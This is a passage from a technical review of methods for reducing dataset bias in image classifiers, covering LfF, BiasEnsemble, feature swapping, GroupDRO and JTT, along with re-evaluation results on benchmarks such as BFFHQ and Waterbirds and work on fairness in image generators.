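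These figures are averages over five runs, each taken at the point in training with the best test accuracy. The extra training does not explain the gains, since LfF reached only 70.70% on BFFHQ with another 5,000 iterations. Averaging the predictions of five biased models inside LfF did not help there either (69.14%), because all five still train on the conflicting images. The gain is least certain where the bias is most severe. When conflicting images made up 0.5% of BFFHQ's training data, BiasEnsemble added 2.2 points to LfF, but the results with and without it both had standard deviations of about 3.

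The figures in the table cover only conflicting test images, except on Colored MNIST. Seo and colleagues later tested LfF with BiasEnsemble on both conflicting and aligned images, again at a share of 1%. On Dogs & Cats, at the point where its accuracy on conflicting images was highest, the combination classified 83.3% of them correctly but only 29.0% of the aligned ones. Its average of 56.2% was lower than that of LfF alone (61.4%) or ordinary training (65.7%). On BFFHQ its accuracy was more balanced, at 73.5% on conflicting images and 76.7% on aligned ones.

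An accuracy of 29% on aligned images, well below chance, suggests that the network had partly reversed the shortcut, predicting "dog" from the fur colour typical of cats. LfF's weights could cause this, because once the conflicting images outweigh the aligned ones, fur colour predicts the opposite animal. BiasEnsemble makes the biased model more certain, so it would also increase this risk.

Seo and colleagues found stronger signs of such a reversal on a version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, that had two biases. The classifier had to predict whether the person was smiling, and most smiling people were young women. On test images with the same biases as the training set, LfF with BiasEnsemble was right only 38.2% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 34.8%, compared with 51.1% for LfF alone and 46.9% for ordinary training. Combining several networks helped on BFFHQ, where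 gender has many visible signs, but it did not make the method work for two separate biases.

### Aligned images that look like conflicting ones

BiasEnsemble can discard some aligned images without much harm because thousands remain. The same mistakes matter far more to a method that uses the discarded images as examples without the bias. On BFFHQ, the majority vote removes about 145 conflicting faces and nearly 1,500 aligned ones from the training data for LfF's biased model, so roughly nine in ten of the discarded images are aligned.

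Park, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes*, start with a narrower pool, the images that most of the five early networks classify wrongly. By their counts, when conflicting examples make up 1% of the training data, this pool contains about 390 faces, nearly three quarters of which are still aligned. They then filter the pool further according to whether the biased model's loss on each image has risen or fallen since early in training.

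The biased model trains only on BiasEnsemble's cleaned data, which excludes the images in the pool, so it cannot memorise them. If its loss on one of these images falls, the model has probably learned to recognise a bias attribute in that image. Its loss on a real conflicting image should rise as it becomes more confident in the wrong class.

The bias-negative score tracks this change. For each image, Park and colleagues keep a running average ℓ of the biased model's loss and compare it with a reference value ℓ_ref from just after the first 1,000 iterations:

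$$\ell_t = 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}_t + 0.9\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_t = 0.9\,(\ell_t - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}) + 0.1\,s_{t-1}.$$

An image stays in the pool only while its score s is above zero. If the average loss on an image of a young woman in deep shade falls from 1.5 to 0.4, its score becomes negative and the image leaves the pool. If the loss on an image of a young man rises from 1.5 to 3.0, that image stays.

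Park and colleagues found that 95.63% of the candidates whose loss was lower after 50,000 iterations than after 1,000 were aligned. On average, the score removed about 200 aligned faces and only eight conflicting ones from the pool. That left about 87 aligned faces and about 96 conflicting ones, or half of the conflicting faces in the training set.

The faces most consistently removed by the score showed clear signs of gender, but most also had deep shade, blur, extreme saturation or unusual make-up. The early networks had not yet learned to recognise gender under those conditions. This is the group's most direct evidence against using early errors to identify conflicting images, because an image learned late may be an odd photograph instead. A partial remedy may be to check whether the biased model's loss on an image falls later in training, since the model eventually learns most of these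 odd photographs. That check needs a biased model that never trains on the candidate images, because otherwise the loss could fall through memorisation.

Another KAIST team, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), had the same difficulty in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* when they tried to find conflicting images with a tool for finding wrong labels. The tool estimates how much the loss on an image would rise if the network had trained without that image. When they applied it directly, in most of their tests fewer than a quarter of the images it picked were conflicting. Jung and colleagues point out that a seagull in a desert still looks like other seagulls, whereas a dog labeled "cat" does not look like cats.

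The tool worked better on a network trained with GCE for only five epochs, and its precision fell with further training. Keeping only the images that three differently initialised networks all picked raised precision by another 16% on average. Even so, some of the 100 highest-scoring faces on BFFHQ were bias-aligned.

Ciranni and colleagues accept Lee and colleagues' diagnosis but still call the training of biased models an open issue. They train their own biased model on generated images, which avoids sorting the real ones.

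### Showing the network where to look

LfF's weights control which images the debiased model learns from, but not which part of each image it uses. Park and colleagues add guidance on which part to use by comparing any training image, usually an aligned one, with an image of the same class from the cleaned pool. If the first shows a waterbird on water and the second shows one in a forest, they have the bird in common.

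The debiased model turns each image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each position. For position n in the first image, with vector z_n, the method finds the most similar vector in the partner, at position i\*. A common-feature score c measures how good the match is:

$$c_n = \frac{z'_{i^*} \cdot z_n}{\max_{i,j}\,(z'_i \cdot z_j)},$$

where a prime marks the partner. But two photographs of waterbirds may also share a tree that has nothing to do with the class. A second score, for relative exploitation, therefore uses heat maps E and E′ of the positions on which the model relies to predict the correct class in each image:

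$$r_n = \left(\frac{2E'_{i^*}}{E'_{i^*} + E_n}\right)^2.$$

This is above 1 if the model relies on the feature more in the partner than in the first image. The method then multiplies the features at position n by max(c_n r_n, 1).

Suppose the bird's wing matches well, with c = 0.9, and has a heat of 0.2 in the first image and 0.8 in the partner. Then r = (1.6/1.0)² = 2.56, and the method multiplies the wing features by about 2.3. The water matches the forest poorly, with c = 0.3, and the heats are 0.9 in the first image and 0.1 in the partner. Then r = 0.04 and the product of c and r is about 0.01, so the multiplier for the water features is 1. The method can strengthen a neglected feature at most fourfold, but it never weakens the background directly.

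Choosing the wrong partner image can reverse the effect. If the partner also shows a bird on water, the water in the two images matches well, and the method strengthens the water feature whenever the model relies on it more in the partner than in the first image.

This guidance starts after 10,000 iterations. The debiased model learns to classify the image from the strengthened features and to make its own features more like them. It also trains directly on the partner. The partner's bias-negative score scales both this training and the feature matching, so a partner with a lower score has less influence. The model doesn't need a partner at test time.

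| Dataset (1% conflicting) | Ordinary training | LfF with BiasEnsemble | Feature swapping with BiasEnsemble | Paired images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFFHQ, conflicting accuracy | 60.96% | 75.08% | 73.48% | 77.56% |
| BAR, conflicting accuracy | 70.55% | 73.36% | 73.29% | 75.14% |
| Waterbirds, unbiased accuracy | 58.07% | 62.58% | 54.10% | 65.22% |

The paired method leads LfF with BiasEnsemble by about 2 to 3 points on each dataset. On BFFHQ, much of that lead comes from the extra training on partners rather than from the guidance on where the network should look. When Park and colleagues removed the guidance but kept the extra training, accuracy fell by only 0.64 points, to 76.92%. When they kept the guidance but removed the extra training, it fell to 74.84%. The guidance contributed more on Waterbirds, where removing it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. This fits a limitation they acknowledge,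 that the method should work best when the bias and the intrinsic attribute are in different parts of the image. A bird is separate from its background, but the signs of age and gender overlap on a face.

The purity of the pool had a larger effect. With all 192 conflicting faces and no aligned ones as partners, accuracy on BFFHQ reached 81.40%. With ten aligned faces for every conflicting one, it fell to 70.90%, below LfF with BiasEnsemble. The number of conflicting faces also mattered, since a clean pool of about 19 gave 75.84%. That was about the same as all 192 mixed with twice as many aligned faces (75.48%), but less than all 192 mixed with an equal number of aligned faces (77.48%).

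BiasEnsemble's clearest failure in the group's own results was also on Waterbirds. Adding it to feature swapping lowered accuracy from 60.05% to 54.10%, below that of ordinary training, and accuracy also fell at the three other shares of conflicting images that Park and colleagues tried. They offer no explanation, but they report the lower of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images, which fell from 47.0% to 28.4%. Since the test set contains equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy on the other kind must have been about 80% with BiasEnsemble.

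They do not say which kind had the lower accuracy. When Seo and colleagues tested LfF with BiasEnsemble on their own version of Waterbirds, it classified 70.7% of the conflicting images correctly but only 43.2% of the aligned ones, so the cause may again be a partly reversed shortcut. The paired method avoided such an imbalance on Waterbirds, with 63.1% accuracy on the kind it classified less accurately and 65.2% overall.

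## Re-testing the methods, and the comparison with GroupDRO and JTT

Most of the gains described so far come from training sets with a conflicting share of 5% or less. Few of the papers explain how the researchers chose their settings or decided when to stop training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* by testing nine methods under one set of rules. They were partly checking their own work, since the nine include feature swapping and BiasEnsemble, and Choo is again the last author.

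The other seven are ordinary training, LfF, ReBias and four methods that require either bias labels or a named type of bias. The four datasets are Colored MNIST, BFFHQ, Waterbirds and BAR. The share of bias-conflicting images ranges from 0.5% (1% for BAR) to 20%. Every result is an average over five runs.

### Choosing a model without the test set

A network changes throughout training, so researchers have to choose which version to keep. They usually pick the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation images. But if those images come from the biased training data, nearly all of them are aligned, and the most accurate version may be the one that relies most on the bias.

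Lee and colleagues propose the Align-Conflict (AC) score instead. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on aligned validation images, a, and on conflicting ones, c:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

Suppose 1% of the validation images conflict with the bias. Model A correctly classifies 98% of the aligned images and 40% of the conflicting ones, while model B correctly classifies 85% and 70%. Model A has the higher overall accuracy, 97.4% to 84.9%, but model B has the higher AC score, 0.77 to 0.57. A classifier that used only the bias would get every aligned image right and every conflicting image wrong, for an AC score of zero.

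Averaged over the nine methods, choosing by AC score instead of plain accuracy raised conflicting accuracy on Waterbirds from 33.3% to 52.1% at a share of 0.5%. On BFFHQ it made almost no difference (51.1% and 51.3%). The score is very coarse when the bias is severe, because the Waterbirds validation set then contains only six conflicting images. If a model gets 98% of the aligned images right, recognising three of the six instead of two raises its score from 0.50 to 0.66.

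Someone must also mark each validation image as aligned or conflicting, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For BFFHQ at 0.5%, that means checking 2,000 faces to find ten conflicting ones. This is a modest amount of work, but whoever does it has to know what the bias is, and these methods are meant for cases where the bias is unknown.

The BiasEnsemble paper and the 2024 paper on paired images reported the best test accuracy that each run reached. This amounts to choosing the model with the test set, which nobody can do in real use. On BFFHQ, with bias-conflicting images making up 1% of the training set, the BiasEnsemble paper found that LfF with BiasEnsemble beat ordinary training by 14.1 points of accuracy on conflicting images. In the re-test, that lead was 5.9 points, and the lead of LfF alone fell from 8.3 points to 3.5. Other differences between the experiments may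 explain part of these drops.

### Where the gains hold

The table shows accuracy on the unbiased test set for ordinary training and the three methods that need neither bias labels nor a named type of bias.

| Dataset | Conflicting share | Ordinary training | LfF | Feature swapping | BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.61% | 62.01% | 59.99% | 66.71% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 81.56% | 86.43% | 84.05% | 88.74% |
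| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.77% | 90.76% | 91.97% | 91.32% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 73.46% | 73.07% | 71.72% | 69.61% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 89.42% | 78.55% | 85.10% | 79.80% |
| BFFHQ | 20% | 95.47% | 83.59% | 91.04% | 89.60% |
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 64.18% | 59.80% | 66.55% | 61.73% |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 79.23% | 72.94% | 77.22% | 77.95% |
| BAR | 1% | 81.36% | 82.11% | 82.82% | 82.46% |
| BAR | 20% | 95.05% | 95.61% | 95.61% | 95.05% |

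The large gains are all on Colored MNIST, and they disappear at 20%. On BFFHQ, the three methods were each tested at five shares, and only BiasEnsemble at 1% beat ordinary training, by 0.9 points. On Waterbirds, LfF and BiasEnsemble trailed ordinary training at every share. Feature swapping beat it at three of the five, but by at most 2.4 points, and its results varied widely between runs.

On bias-conflicting images, the debiasing methods compare better with ordinary training when the bias is severe. On BFFHQ at 2%, ordinary training reached 64.3% and BiasEnsemble 72.0%. But at 5%, ordinary training reached 80.3%, ahead of LfF (69.4%), feature swapping (78.9%) and BiasEnsemble (73.4%). LfF was also about 11 points less accurate than ordinary training on bias-aligned images.

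Lee and colleagues find this surprising, since these methods are designed to emphasise conflicting images. A likely reason is that at a share of 20%, the biased model sees 3,600 conflicting faces and can learn a lot about age from them, so its mistakes no longer identify the conflicting images. Fazla and Hashemi's condition supports this explanation, because at that share the bias must be about 1.7 times as strong as the intrinsic feature to be learned first.

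Another result from the re-test fits this explanation. When Lee and colleagues replaced LfF's biased model on BFFHQ with a much smaller network, the biased model's accuracy on conflicting validation images fell from 74% to 57%, while the debiased model's accuracy on the unbiased test set rose from 73.4% to 80.5%. That 73.4% matches LfF's result at a 1% share, where BiasEnsemble reached 79.0%. Shrinking one network therefore helped LfF at least as much as adding BiasEnsemble's five networks did, and it reduced the compute needed for training.

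A dataset with 20% conflicting images is still biased. At that share, classifiers trained in the ordinary way were 19.5 points more accurate on aligned than on conflicting images in Waterbirds, and 5.1 points more accurate in BFFHQ. Such mild biases may also be closer to those found in practice. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) reports that biases in real datasets are weaker and less widespread than in the usual benchmarks. On its measure of how widespread they are, the benchmarks score 1, while COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, scores 0.08 and COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, scores 0.15.

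No method was best in every test. ReBias, which needs the type of bias to be specified, had the highest unbiased accuracy on BFFHQ at all five shares. On Colored MNIST at 0.5% it reached only 21.6%, far below ordinary training, although the 2021 feature-swapping paper had reported 70.5%. The choice of network may explain much of the difference, because the re-test used a simple fully connected network for Colored MNIST, whereas ReBias had originally used convolutional layers. Lee and colleagues chose the simpler network partly because it produced larger differences between methods, although that does not make the benchmark more realistic.

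### How GroupDRO and JTT work

Two methods from outside Choo's group are common points of comparison. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses bias labels to divide the training images into groups, one for each combination of class and bias attribute. Waterbirds has four: each kind of bird on each background. Instead of the average loss, GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

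$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right],$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ for the loss and P_g for the distribution of images in group g.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) explain in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that each group has a weight, which training multiplies by exp(η × loss) before rescaling the weights to add up to one. Suppose the four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0. With a step size η of 0.5, one update raises the weight of the last group from 0.25 to about 0.45.

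JTT needs no bias labels for the training images. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, who proposed it in *Just Train Twice* (2021), first train an ordinary classifier and collect the set E of training images that it gets wrong. They then train a second classifier in which those images count λ times as much as the others:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

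JTT is close to LfF, but its first model has no special loss to make it more biased, and the weights stay fixed while the second model trains. It shares LfF's difficulty with unusual aligned images. If 100 of 10,000 images conflict, and the first model misclassifies 80 of those and only 1% of the aligned images, E contains 80 conflicting images and 99 aligned ones.

| Method | Bias labels for training images | How the authors choose settings | How it finds conflicting images | Usual measure |
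|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Yes | Validation images with bias labels | From the labels | Worst-group accuracy |
| JTT | No | Validation images with bias labels | Errors of an ordinary first model | Worst-group accuracy |
| Feature swapping | No | Not specified | High loss under a biased model | Unbiased or conflicting accuracy |
| BiasEnsemble | No | Best test accuracy | Votes of five briefly trained biased models | Unbiased or conflicting accuracy |

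### Results on Waterbirds

Choo's papers do not include GroupDRO or JTT in their main results tables. The BiasEnsemble paper mentions GroupDRO only as one of the methods that need bias labels. Readers therefore have to compare results across papers, which is unreliable, as the Waterbirds results show.

Later papers, such as *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), usually quote worst-group accuracies of 91.4% for GroupDRO and 86.7% for JTT. These figures come from ResNet-50, a fairly large network pretrained on ImageNet. In their re-test, Lee and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18 with random initial weights and reported average accuracy over aligned and conflicting images. Feature swapping reached 74.4% at a share of 5%. This lower figure is no evidence that JTT is the better method, because a pretrained network already has useful features for recognising birds.

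Even results for the same method vary greatly. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) lists GroupDRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, using figures from an earlier benchmark. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranges from 45.9% with a ResNet-18 in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* to 72.6% with a ResNet-50 in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a difference larger than most claimed improvements.

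Some of the remaining errors on Waterbirds come from wrong labels for three species. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

Newer methods match GroupDRO without using bias labels. Li and colleagues' method compares how several pretrained networks divide up each class, then retrains only the final layer of the classifier. It reaches 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the bias. GroupDRO's figures in the same table are 91.4% and 88.9%. But Li and colleagues retrain the final layer on the validation images. Asaad and colleagues point out that in Waterbirds these are balanced between the two backgrounds within each class. A balanced set contains a lot of information about the bias even without labels. The CelebA result does not have this advantage.

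Asaad and colleagues' own method reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when they chose its settings using bias labels on the validation images, and 74.2% when they chose them without those labels. On Waterbirds, where the validation images are balanced, the difference was only 0.3 points. A method called "label-free" because it trains without bias labels can therefore still benefit considerably from using them in tuning.

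### Direct comparisons

Asaad and colleagues also compare feature swapping, LfF, JTT and GroupDRO in a table. All figures are unbiased accuracy, except those for BFFHQ, which are conflicting accuracy.

| Dataset and conflicting share | Ordinary training | JTT | LfF | Feature swapping | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.2% | 53.0% | 52.5% | 65.2% | 63.1% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 84.2% |
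| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.1% | 24.7% | 28.6% | 29.8% | 33.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.4% | 42.2% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 57.3% |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 56.7% | 65.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | – |

Feature swapping beats GroupDRO on Colored MNIST even though GroupDRO uses bias labels. This fits the argument that a network needs varied conflicting examples, since GroupDRO can only give more weight to the few that exist. But Asaad and colleagues got better results than GroupDRO by using the labels simply to sample every group equally often, reaching 77.7% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting examples.

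Asaad and colleagues copied the baseline results in the table from a 2023 paper. The Colored MNIST figures at 0.5% for ordinary training, LfF and feature swapping are the same as in the original feature-swapping paper, so they are not a new test of the method.

The ranking of the methods on BFFHQ evidently depends on who runs the experiment. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, measured conflicting accuracy themselves with a pretrained ResNet-18. Feature swapping reached 66.0%, well ahead of JTT at 56.1% and ordinary training at 55.9%. In Asaad and colleagues' table, JTT was slightly ahead of feature swapping. Ciranni and colleagues report 62.2% for JTT, about the same as LfF.

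Feature swapping and JTT perform almost the same on a harder dataset, Multi-bias MNIST, which adds seven bias attributes to each digit, including letters, items of clothing and their colours. With each attribute conflicting in 10% of images, Han and colleagues report 25.2% for ordinary training, 25.3% for JTT and 25.8% for feature swapping. Their own method reached 62.2%. It trains a biased model with GCE, then samples images more often the lower the probability that model assigns to their labels. Learning from a biased model's mistakes can therefore still work with several biases.

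BiasEnsemble is missing from all three of these comparisons, and the 2026 table by Li and colleagues includes neither BiasEnsemble nor feature swapping.

### From accuracy to fairness

Lee and colleagues also measured fairness in their re-test, using a ratio based on equality of opportunity:

$$\mathrm{EO} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B=0, Y=1)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B=1, Y=1)}.$$

Here Y is the true class, Ŷ the prediction and B the bias attribute. For waterbirds, the ratio is the proportion recognised on land divided by the proportion recognised on water. If a classifier recognises 40% of them on land and 95% on water, the ratio is 0.42. A ratio of 1 means the background makes no difference.

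Choosing models by AC score instead of accuracy raised the average ratio on Waterbirds from 0.38 to 0.60 when 0.5% of the images conflicted with the bias. The nine training methods were the same in both cases, so a difference in fairness between two methods can largely reflect how each final model was chosen.

The ratio can also improve because accuracy on the favoured group falls. If the classifier above still recognised 40% of waterbirds on land but only 60% on water, its ratio would rise to 0.67. This happened to some extent in the re-test, where average accuracy on aligned Waterbirds images fell from about 88% to 81% as accuracy on conflicting images rose. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the classifier had reversed the shortcut, although Lee and colleagues describe a high ratio as fair.

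Good results on BFFHQ would be weak evidence of fairness even if the ratio were exactly 1. A classifier could be equally accurate for men and women on BFFHQ's balanced test set and still do badly for one ethnic group, or for older women. The harm also depends on how the classifier is used. When a shop checks customers' ages, mistaking a child for an adult has different consequences from mistaking an adult for a child, but overall accuracy counts both errors equally.

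In experiments on other data, balance on one attribute did not carry over to others. Li and colleagues trained GroupDRO to recognise emotions in recorded speech, using the speakers' race to define the groups. When they divided the speakers by both race and sex, its worst-group accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 59.5% for ordinary training. This was a single run without tuning. Using CelebA, Jo and colleagues trained GroupDRO on blond men without glasses and tested it on blond men with glasses. Its worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the standard dataset.

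### Bias in image generators

Choo has since co-authored work on social bias in systems that generate images from text. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion for the "face of successful man with his house" and found that it mostly generated men from a limited range of racial backgrounds. Earlier corrections made the men more diverse but also changed the houses, which introduced a new stereotype by showing some racial groups in front of poorer or more run-down homes.

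Their method, Entanglement-Free Attention, is meant to change the person in an image without changing the rest. It acts on the generator's attention layers, which control how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the image. For each attribute, such as "female" or "Asian", a small added network learns where to strengthen that attribute and by how much. Training uses outlines of the people in the images so that the network learns to leave the background unchanged. For each request, the system picks an attribute at random, with equal probability, and applies it. Park and colleagues report that this reduces bias while preserving other content better than earlier methods.

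Unlike LfF or feature swapping, this method requires the user to name the bias and list its possible values in advance. The main experiments use two genders and four racial categories (White, Black, Asian and Indian). The user also decides what counts as fair. Equal shares are the default, but the user can get any other mix without retraining by changing the sampling frequencies.

The paper is also more direct about social harm than the evaluation study, which treats fairness mainly as a number to improve. Park, Choo and colleagues write that biases in generated images can reinforce discriminatory perceptions of social groups and influence public opinion and decisions.
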